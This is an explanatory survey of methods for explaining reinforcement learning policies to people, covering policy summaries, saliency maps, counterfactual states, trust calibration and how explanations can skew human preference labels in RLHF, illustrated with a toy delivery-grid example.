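# Explaining reinforcement learning policies to people: methods, trust and the quality of human feedback

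## Policies, explanations, trust and preference labels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list successes in robotics, communication networks, finance, and games such as Go and StarCraft. Training usually produces a neural network, whose actions come without explanations. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide them. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trace interest in the field to an explainable AI project at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

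People want explanations because they may have to decide whether to leave a task to the program, or to judge its behaviour so that further training can correct it. Explanations do not always help with either. They can raise people's trust in a program that performs badly, and they can change their feedback without improving it.

### States, actions and rewards

At each step, the program that acts, called the agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then puts the agent in a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and the goal of training is a policy that collects as much total reward as possible.

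Suppose, for example, that a delivery vehicle drives on a grid of streets. The state is the map with the vehicle's position on it, and the actions are moves of one cell north, south, east or west. Every move subtracts 1 from the reward. Moving onto a cell with a coin also adds 1, so the net reward for that move is zero, and the coin stays there afterwards. Reaching the goal adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either event ends the trip.

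These rules simplify a game that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built for experiments on human feedback in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). Their version also has brick roads and roadblocks, and gives no penalty for making the final move. They wanted a task in which people easily spot bad driving but struggle to work out the best route from most positions, which they consider typical of many real tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the same kind of map and nearly the same rewards in later labelling experiments.

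Suppose the vehicle stands at a junction. The road east reaches the goal in four moves but passes a sheep. The road north takes eight moves and has two coins and no sheep. Without accidents, going east earns 50 − 4 = 46 and going north earns 50 − 8 + 2 = 44.

Now suppose that the policy has a flaw: on the cell beside the sheep, it steers into the animal one time in ten. A collision on the third move brings −3 − 50 = −53. The expected total for going east is therefore 0.9 × 46 + 0.1 × (−53) = 36.1, and north, at 44, is the better choice. These expected totals are Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward expected after taking that action there and following the policy from then on:

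Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the less later rewards count. In the delivery game γ is 1, so they count in full. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected total from that state when the policy also chooses the first action. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the vehicle turns north at the junction, so the junction has a value of 44.

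### Why a trained policy gives no reasons

A table can hold the Q-values for one fixed map of ten by ten cells, since four actions per cell make 400 values. No table can hold a Q-value for every possible camera image, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the Q-values or the policy itself. The network takes in the state as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of weighted sums, and outputs a number for each action. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs lead to high reward, but it does not tie any particular weight to a notion such as "sheep". Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call it intractable to understand the whole network by following each parameter. They write that even experts cannot tell which features of the situation it uses. Their example is a navigation system that recommends an odd route without giving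 a reason, so the driver cannot tell whether it is avoiding a traffic jam or is wrong.

Even a readable table would not explain the policy, because an entry such as 36.1 contains no information about a sheep. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) see it as a core problem that a value adds up rewards over many possible futures without showing when or where they arrive. For example, a Q-value of 46 fits both a four-move drive without coins and a six-move drive past two coins.

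This is one reason a policy is harder to explain than a classifier, a program that sorts single inputs into categories. If a classifier labels a photograph "sheep", the explanation covers one input and one output, so marking the decisive pixels may be enough. Many early methods for reinforcement learning came from that setting, with the action in place of the label, and Ruggeri and colleagues object that these methods neglect the sequence. At the junction, the vehicle turns north to avoid a possible collision two cells down a road it never takes, and marking parts of the present scene can't convey that by itself.

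Long sequences of actions are also hard to explain. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone who reads an explanation of each action may still miss the larger plan, so researchers have tried to explain behaviour at different scales. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of actions or the whole policy.

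### Faithful and plausible explanations

The vehicle turns north because of the sheep, then passes two coins and delivers. Without the sheep, east would be worth 46 and the vehicle would turn east. A bystander would probably say that it went north for the coins, which fits everything in view but is wrong. North would still be worth 42 if the coins were removed, against 36.1 for east, so the vehicle would turn north anyway.

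The bystander's explanation is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for programs that process language, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, but it also applies to policies. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider confusing the two dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

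Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings can't show whether an explanation matches a network's workings, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. They also reject testing whether people do their own task better with the explanation than without it, because a false explanation can still be useful. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested four explanation methods with the game Ms. Pacman. Only one helped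 people beat chance at identifying an agent's goal, and how well people said they understood did not track their accuracy.

Complete faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and so will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. For example, "It avoids roads with sheep" might hold on every map with one sheep but fail where each road has several. There is still no settled way to measure how faithful an explanation is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can change between tasks or models.

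### Trust, reliance and calibration

Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions by imitating explanations that people wrote. Milani and colleagues warn that these explanations may increase trust in the agent without reflecting how it makes decisions. Whether the added trust does harm depends on how well the agent performs and how people use it.

The classic account of how trust differs from reliance comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on or accepting its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a controller and still steer by hand because there is no time to engage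 it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Researchers therefore cannot use a trust questionnaire in place of a record of what people did.

People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust.

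Trust needs to be accurate for each kind of situation, not only on average. Suppose the delivery vehicle completes 98 of 100 trips on maps without sheep and 60 of 100 on maps with them. Someone who expects 79 successes on either kind of map is exactly right over an even mix, but has no basis for deciding when to take the wheel. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust separates high capability from low. An explanation that raises both guesses to 90 increases trust, but the person still cannot tell a safe trip from a risky one. A good explanation would raise the guess for maps without sheep and lower the guess for maps with them.

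### From preference labels to a reward

The designers of the delivery game specified its reward themselves. For many tasks nobody can do this, so engineers estimate the reward from human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person, called the labeller, sees two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and says which is better, and this answer is a preference label. An algorithm uses many labels to fit a reward model, which is a function that scores behaviour. Engineers then train a policy on those scores as if they were the true reward.

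To get from choices to scores, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual preference model is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(score of A − score of B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two segments have equal scores, the probability that the labeller prefers either one is one half. A difference of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring segment to 0.73, and a difference of 3 raises it to 0.95. Most work scores a segment by summing its rewards, though Knox and colleagues argue for measuring how far the segment falls short of the best possible driving. The algorithm fits the reward model by maximum likelihood, making the labels as probable as possible by minimising the sum of −log P(the choice the labeller made) over all pairs. If a labeller answers "same", Knox and colleagues count half a vote for each side.

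Suppose labellers compare pairs of segments that differ only in that one crosses a coin. If 73 of 100 pick the coin, the most likely score for a coin is ln(73/27), or about 1, which is its true reward. If a caption then draws attention to coins and 90 of 100 pick the coin, the labels look better, since the segment with the coin really is the better one. But the formula treats greater agreement as a larger difference in reward, so the fitted score rises to ln(90/10), or about 2.2. If other comparisons have set the penalty for each move at 1, driving onto the coin and off again now earns a net reward of 0.2. With no time limit, the best policy under this reward is to keep doing so forever and never deliver. If the caption had made people more consistent about every feature in the same proportion, all the scores would have grown by the same factor and the best route would not have changed.

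In a game, the researchers know the true reward, so they can find such an error. When the labels are the only evidence of what people want, a shift from 73 to 90 shows that the caption had an effect, but not whether the effect was good.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, observe that developers want to know why their agent fails, end users want to know whether it is trustworthy, and regulators want accountability. Gyevnar and Towers similarly distinguish debugging an agent from working alongside one, and warn that an explanation made for debugging may do nothing to calibrate an end user's trust. Labellers are also an audience for explanations, because their answers determine what the agent learns next.

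A developer has to change the reward, the inputs or the training situations, so the explanation must be faithful and specific enough to distinguish causes that produce similar behaviour. Rachum and colleagues illustrate this with the design of a planned benchmark, which has no results yet. In a six-by-six grid with treasures worth 10 and 1, an agent settles for the small ones. One possible fault is a discount factor of 0.3 where it should be 0.99. A large treasure five moves away then counts for 10 × 0.3⁴, about 0.08, which is less than a small one that is one move away. Another possible fault is a reward table in which someone has cut the large treasure from 10 to 1.5. Video clips of the two agents could look much the same, but the faults need different repairs. To tell them apart, a developer needs the expected rewards, broken down by kind and by time, or a test of how the agent behaves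 when one thing in its situation changes.

An operator cannot repair the agent and only has to decide whether to use it for a particular trip on a particular map. To decide, the operator needs to know where the agent succeeds and where it fails. A policy summary, which is a small set of clips or a text chosen to convey how the agent behaves overall, suits that decision if it includes the failures. Even a faithful, detailed account of one turn at one junction does not suit it. Operators who share a task with the agent also need to know what it is about to do. In an example from Gyevnar and Towers, a computer-controlled soldier tells a player, who controls a villager, that it will cross a bridge because an enemy is coming. The player can then move the villager to where the soldier can protect it.

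The labeller compares two segments and does not judge the policy behind them. This requires knowing accurately what happened in each segment and what it leads to, such as the number of moves, the coins, and how close the vehicle now is to the goal or to a sheep. The agent's reasons are less useful and may get in the way. A labeller who learns that the vehicle took a long detour to avoid a sheep may reward the caution, even when the shorter road was safe for a vehicle that steers straight. An explanation for labellers should make the consequences easier to see without suggesting which segment is better. This is hard because pointing something out gives it extra weight.

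## Choosing which behaviour to show

A policy summary replaces a long recording of behaviour with a few clips, so its value depends on which clips it contains. Before handing a trip to the delivery vehicle, an operator could watch a long recording of it driving, but most of the footage would show open road, and the operator might give up before the first sheep appeared. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 lists 29 methods for summarising policies, 13 of which show sequences of behaviour.

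### Ranking moments by what is at stake

The usual benchmark for such summaries is an algorithm from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. It treats a state as important if a wrong action there would cost a lot of future reward. The importance of a state is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a

Suppose the vehicle is two moves from the goal, with a sheep on the cell to its west. Driving towards the goal is worth 50 − 2 = 48. Two of the other moves take the vehicle one cell out of its way, which adds two moves to the trip, so each is worth 46. Steering into the sheep is worth −1 − 50 = −51. The importance of this state is 48 − (−51) = 99. In open ground five moves from the goal, driving towards the goal is worth 45 and the other three moves are worth 43 each, so the importance is only 2.

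HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through simulated games, scores every state and keeps a list of the highest-scoring ones. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. A single frame would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm also saves the states just before and after. It then waits a set number of steps before considering another state, which keeps the clips from overlapping. Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games, a list of five clips and a wait of 50 steps. Each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the high-scoring one.

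All five clips could still show much the same near miss. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, and replaces it if the new state scores higher. A second encounter with a sheep can then replace only the first, so a junction with a much lower score can stay on the list. This requires a measure of how similar two states are.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pacman. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the score, and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.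 Clips from the start misled people who were comparing the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on.

The advantage over random clips was statistically significant for only one of the three pairs, but in a second experiment, with 48 people, it held for all three. Variety helped with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with plain HIGHLIGHTS. Many viewers mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

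### Faults that never reach the summary

People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy in these experiments. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary think it is enough because they do not know what it left out.

A summary that selects states by importance can easily leave out small, frequent mistakes. Suppose that in open ground the vehicle's network values the correct direction at 44 and a wrong one at 44.5, when the true values are 45 and 43. The vehicle turns the wrong way and wastes two moves. If the network values the other two actions at 43, the state's importance is 1.5, too low for it to be chosen over an encounter with a sheep. Ten such mistakes on every trip would reduce the reward by 20 points each time, but someone who had watched five skilful escapes from sheep would not know about them.

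Because the score relies on the agent's own Q-values, errors in them can also hide the worst danger. A vehicle that never learned to avoid sheep might assign the four actions available beside one values of 48, 46, 46 and 46. The state's importance then falls from 99 to 2, and the summary omits the situation in which the operator most needs to take the wheel. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people consider important, and propose combining the scores of several agents as one remedy.

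The clips that are included can give a lopsided picture. Milani and colleagues note that importance scores tend to select extreme behaviour, where the agent risks doing very badly. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that these are not necessarily the states an agent should aim for. Viewers also cannot tell whether a near miss happens on every trip or once in fifty. Some of Amir and Amir's participants justified their choice of agent by a single event, and the researchers recommend that summaries show how likely each situation is.

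Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) extended the method in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, using more than the largest gap in Q-values to choose clips so that the clips would show an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the rewards the agent expects.

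A 2020 extension of HIGHLIGHTS subtracts the second-highest Q-value from the highest, instead of subtracting the lowest. The gap between best and worst makes little sense when there are many possible actions, since no competent agent would choose the worst one. But in the delivery game, the new score is 48 − 46 = 2 beside the sheep and 45 − 43 = 2 in open ground, so the state beside the sheep no longer stands out.

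Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract a state's average Q-value from its highest and call the state critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. The state beside the sheep scores 48 − 22.25 = 25.75, compared with 45 − 43.5 = 1.5 in open ground. Their other definition uses no Q-values and counts a state as critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there. This works only if training has rewarded the policy for acting randomly wherever the choice does not matter. They recorded 10,000 steps of simulated driving and sorted the most critical tenth into ten clusters of similar states. To give people varied examples, they showed the most critical state from each cluster.

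Huang and colleagues hoped that viewers would also learn from the states missing from a set of critical states. If a self-driving car's critical states include no red lights, for example, a passenger should be ready to brake at one. They tested this with 72 people and the video game Pong, using sets of critical states they had put together by hand. People who saw the agent make a wrong move in a critical state trusted it much less. When the set lacked an important state, trust ratings did not fall significantly, and people showed only a weak tendency to take control more often.

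In a second study, 60 people judged two driving policies with similar crash rates, one of which failed in a few simple traffic situations. Participants saw critical states, random states or a one-minute recording, then rated how likely they would be to take control in several pictured situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the weaker policy than from the other. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy, so seeing critical states raised trust in both policies and made it depend more on which one was driving.

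### Choosing examples for what the viewer will infer

Someone who has seen five clips of an agent has to guess how it behaves everywhere else. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) choose examples to make those guesses as accurate as possible, which requires an assumption about how people generalise. Viewers may work out the agent's goal and then plan as it would, as in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Alternatively, they may look for the most similar example and expect the same action, as an imitation learning algorithm would. For example, a viewer who infers that a vehicle avoids sheep can predict its route on an unfamiliar map, while one who matches examples expects it to turn north because it turned north on a similar map.

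Lage and colleagues first tested summaries on software instead of people. The software usually predicted the policy best when they had chosen the examples to suit its way of generalising. They then gave 147 people one summary each and asked them to predict nine actions in states that were not in the summary.

One task used a simulator of HIV treatment. Participants saw six blood measurements as a bar chart and predicted which of two drugs, if any, the agent would give. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs. Participants got 45% right with examples chosen for imitation and 33% with examples chosen for inferring the reward, where guessing would get 25%. This fits how they described their own reasoning, as 78% said they matched similar cases and only one person described working out the agent's purpose.

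The other task used a grid of coloured tiles, where guessing would get 20% right. The choice of examples made no difference, as people got 38% right with examples chosen for imitation and 37% with examples chosen for inferring the reward. About 27% of people described working out the agent's goal and 15% described matching, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who described working out the goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who described matching. But these groups had only 20 and 11 people, and people chose their own approach, so those who did well may just have understood the task better.

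The software did much better than people, getting 67% to 78% right on HIV treatment and 78% to 100% on the grid when the examples suited it. One reason may be that people used cues the agent ignored. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by tile colour. Examples that are ideal for an algorithm may therefore be far from ideal for a person, and Lage and colleagues suggest involving people in the selection.

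### Showing where two policies part ways

An operator choosing between two vehicles needs to see how they differ, but separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries may not show this. If both vehicles handle sheep well, both sets of clips show the same escapes, even if one vehicle wanders in open ground.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares two policies by finding states where they choose different actions. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the algorithm checks what the other agent would do. When they disagree, the second agent follows its own policy for a few steps while the algorithm records both paths. The algorithm then returns to the leader's path until the next disagreement. Later the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which parts of the game are reached.

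Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars that overtake on different sides may end up in the same place, even if each network rated the other's choice as poor. The algorithm therefore ranks disagreements by where they lead:

importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(other agent's last state)|

Here V is the sum of both agents' valuations of a state, after rescaling to a common range. A disagreement scores high if one agent ends up in a state that both networks rate as good and the other in a state that both rate as bad. If both networks make the same error, the ranking will reflect it.

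Amitai and Amir tested this on 74 people with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three agents averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. People saw either disagreement clips or HIGHLIGHTS clips, which in this study were chosen by the gap between the best and second-best actions. Those who saw disagreement clips picked the better agent significantly more often in all three pairings. With HIGHLIGHTS, many people underrated the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs, which looked indecisive.

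The benefit was less clear when 45 people had to say which of two simulated drivers gave more priority to something, such as speed or distance from other cars. People did significantly better with disagreement clips for one pair of drivers, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the bottom lane. In both studies, people were about equally confident and satisfied with either kind of summary. A developer could use the same method to compare a policy before and after an update.

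Sometimes a person wants to know what the agent will probably do next. Mark Towers and three co-authors introduced the dataset similarity explanation for this in 2024. It finds a situation in the agent's training data that is similar to the current one and plays a video of what the agent did next. This was the method that beat chance in the Ms. Pacman test by Towers and colleagues, with 53% correct against an expected 25%. The video shows real behaviour, but if it dates from early in training, the agent may have since learned to act differently.

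### Text in place of clips

Viewers of clips have to find the patterns in an agent's behaviour themselves, but language models can now describe those patterns in words. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 games and used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into text. A language model then read the log and summarised the agent's behaviour. They used GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have long overtaken. Because its answers varied, they generated ten summaries, represented the meaning of each as a point, and chose the fifth closest to the average, since the closest summaries tended to be too general and the furthest too tied to particular situations.

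Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video for each agent and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the model's text covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's points. They all rejected the model's claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

In a larger study, 192 people compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos of agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. People clearly preferred the text, and 75.5% considered it better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. They then read or watched a summary and picked the matching agent from three short videos. They did this for an efficient agent, a short-sighted one and one that acted at random. Accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the three, but readers were significantly more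 confident than viewers for the short-sighted agent.

Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's actions. But the language model had only the log of observations, actions and rewards, with no access to the network or its Q-values, so any reason it gave was a guess based on behaviour. The students had also watched videos, so their approval is some evidence that the descriptions were accurate, but not that the reasons were. A stronger model would probably describe behaviour better, but its reasons would still be guesses if it had only the same log. Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each claim in the text with clips that demonstrate it, which would at least let readers check the descriptions.

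### Summaries for teams of agents

A team of robots, each with its own policy and a limited view, is harder to summarise than a single robot. An operator has to know which robot does which task, which tasks need several robots and which tasks must come first. If the summary shows separate clips of each robot, the operator has to work this out.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents an algorithm that draws a diagram of tasks instead. Suppose one robot clears a door and then lifts a beam, while another puts out a fire and then helps with the beam. The algorithm reads each robot's list of completed tasks, makes one node per task and labels it with the robots that took part. It draws an arrow from each task to the same robot's next one, then deletes arrows that longer paths make redundant. The diagram has arrows from the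 door and the fire to the beam, but none between the door and the fire, because the robots' lists don't show which came first.

In a simulated rescue with nine robots and seven tasks, the diagram had eight nodes, while separate behaviour graphs for each robot had 534 nodes in total. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because one diagram covers a single run while the graphs covered 100, and all 100 runs produced different diagrams.

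For a test with 20 people, Boggess and colleagues turned the diagrams into summaries made up of tables of who does what and lists of ordering rules. The summaries showed the three most frequent plans and the likelihood of each. Participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summaries, compared with 3.1 with the separate graphs. The graphs highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks, but these sequences may not combine into the team's most likely plan. Participants rated the summaries slightly higher for completeness and about the same on the other six measures, including understanding and trust, even though they had just learned their scores with each format.

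## Explaining an action by its inputs and by altered situations

A policy summary shows how the delivery vehicle usually drives, but an operator who sees it turn north at the junction may want to know why. A saliency map marks the parts of the scene that the decision depends on. A counterfactual shows a changed scene in which the vehicle would have turned east. Both have helped people spot flaws in agents, but counterfactuals have so far not helped people choose the right agent for a job or work out how to prevent its failures.

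### Blurring parts of the picture

Researchers can find out what a decision depends on by altering one part of the agent's input and measuring how much the output changes. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* with agents that play video games from the screen image. They blurred a small patch of the image and blended it into its surroundings. In Pong, a blur over the ball makes the network less certain where the ball is. A grey square would also hide the ball, but its edges would give the network something new to react to.

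They then run the network on both images and score the patch:

S = ½ ‖u(original) − u(blurred)‖²

Here u is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network converts into action probabilities. Repeating this every five pixels takes 256 blurs for an 80-by-80-pixel image, and the scores are shown as a coloured layer over the screen. A separate map, computed with ½(V(original) − V(blurred))², shows which parts of the image affect V, the network's estimate of the state's value.

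After watching their Pong agent play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen before aiming at the top. The maps showed that it paid attention to its own paddle but hardly any to the approaching ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that beats one predictable opponent. Later experiments that altered the games showed that such interpretations of the maps can be wrong.

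They also built agents with a known flaw. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action in a few pixels at the top of the screen, then trained new agents to imitate the expert. These agents could copy the hint without learning to watch the game. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. Both kinds scored at least as well as people and looked alike when they played, but the flawed agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

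In a survey, 31 students watched videos of a flawed agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The number who judged the control agent more robust rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may account for some of the gain. But with the maps, two thirds correctly named the hint pixels as the flawed agent's main source of information. The flaw also suited the method because it was in one fixed place on the screen.

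Most researchers have used saliency maps for this kind of exploration. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to measure how an agent's attention shifts during training. It cites a 2021 study in which, as agents performed better, their attention moved closer to where human players look.

### Keeping what bears on the chosen action

Part of a scene can affect the network's output without explaining the choice. At the junction, removing the sheep raises the state's value from 44 to 46, and removing the coins lowers it from 44 to 42. Because the value map squares the change, the sheep and the coins get the same score of 2, although only the sheep made the vehicle turn north. A 2018 method by Iyer and others does worse here because it measures how far the chosen action's Q-value falls when something is removed. North is worth 44 with or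 without the sheep, so the sheep scores 0 and the coins score 2. That map would support the bystander's belief that the vehicle went north for the coins.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, propose a score called SARFA that compares the chosen action with its alternatives. It first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / sum of exp Q(s, b) over all actions b

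If â is the chosen action and s′ is the state with one feature removed, the fall in the chosen action's share is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Puri and colleagues call this part specificity. In one of their chess positions, the program wins material with a bishop move. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so the shares barely change and the queen correctly gets a low score.

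The other part, relevance, reduces the score if removing the feature mainly affects other actions. SARFA calculates shares among the other actions alone, before and after the removal, and measures the difference between them as D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is 0 if those shares stay the same and grows as they move apart. In the chess position, removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so D is large and the pawn scores low. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

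K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose that, at the junction, west and south each take the vehicle one cell out of its way and are worth 42. Removing the sheep cuts north's share from 0.79 to 0.10, so Δp is 0.69. Removing the coins hardly changes north's share, and they score 0.003, so SARFA correctly ranks the sheep above the coins. But the sheep's final score is only 0.28, because removing it makes east much better than west or south, which reduces K to 0.18. The relevance term lowers a feature's score when the feature affects other actions, yet agents often choose one action because of what is wrong with another.

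To test the maps, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps and 57% with no map. They solved 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method, which highlighted many uninvolved pieces, and 25% with maps from Iyer's method. Puri and colleagues write that Iyer's maps were slightly better than none, which contradicts their own figures. The experiment shows that focused maps helped players find the winning move and cluttered maps hindered them, but not that players understood how the program chose its moves.

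### Generating a counterfactual image

A saliency map can mark the sheep without showing whether the vehicle is avoiding it or heading for it. A counterfactual state is the original situation changed just enough that the policy would choose a different action. At the junction, it is the same scene without the sheep. For a video game, a program has to draw the altered screen. It cannot just adjust pixels until the action changes, because changes too small to see may be enough to change the action.

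Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, train an encoder to compress each screen into 16 numbers and a generator to redraw the screen from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. They also train another network to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, and train the encoder to prevent this. The generator must therefore use the probabilities to draw the parts of the screen relevant to the action, so changing the probabilities changes those parts.

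The new probabilities have to be ones the agent might really produce. Olson and colleagues therefore start from the agent's own internal representation of the screen, compressed to a point z₀, and search for a point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

Here π(z, a′) is the probability that the agent takes the wanted action a′ at that point. The squared distance penalizes large changes, and the logarithmic term falls as the wanted action becomes more likely.

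They tested the images with two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, one of which could not see its own ship. Thirty people who were not machine learning experts watched a video of each agent, said which one was malfunctioning and guessed what that agent could not see. They then studied ten counterfactuals per agent, noted which objects each agent seemed to use, saw a chart of their own answers and answered the original questions again. The share who picked the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. Nobody had identified the exact flaw from the videos, but 60% did after the counterfactuals.

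Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the closest one in which the agent took a different action. In this group, the share who picked the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, which was not a statistically significant change, and only 17% identified the exact flaw. Some of the closest frames were very different from the original, with many aliens added or removed. They could also show the ship in a new position, while in the generated images for the flawed agent the ship never moved. The generated images were less realistic but more informative, because they kept everything else the same.

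Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed images made by this method back to the agents and found that only 17% to 28% produced the intended action. Their own method treats the problem as image translation, like turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. It groups screens by the action the agent takes in them. A generator takes a screen and a target action and produces a new screen. A second network classifies the new screen as real or generated and predicts which action the agent would take there. The generator must also translate the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. Training requires only screens labelled with the agent's actions, so the method works without access to the agent's network.

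These images produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases. Some may have failed because the generator was trained using the second network's predictions of the agent's action, which can be wrong. The check may also be too strict, because the agents normally receive four successive frames, which let them detect movement, but Huber and colleagues gave them four copies of the same image.

In their user study, participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents, not just spot a defect. The agents had been trained with different rewards, for eating blue ghosts, for eating power pills or for staying alive. Participants saw five states per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Out of 3 points, the 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8, the 28 who saw images made by Olson's method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw the new images averaged 1.65. The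 new method was significantly better than either alternative. For these agents, its images had produced the intended action only about half the time, so people probably learned from some false examples. They could still answer correctly, because an image that fails to produce the intended action may still change an object that matters to the agent.

Participants then chose which agent should play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive longest. Neither kind of counterfactual significantly affected these choices. Counterfactuals also did not make people more satisfied, and those who saw images made by Olson's method were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

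### States the agent can reach

Two situations can look almost the same even though getting from one to the other takes many steps. If a wall separates two neighbouring cells, moving a vehicle from one to the other barely changes the picture but may require a long drive. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, argue that such a counterfactual is poor advice for someone who wants to reach the altered situation. Conditions may also change on the way, so the agent may no longer take the expected action on arrival.

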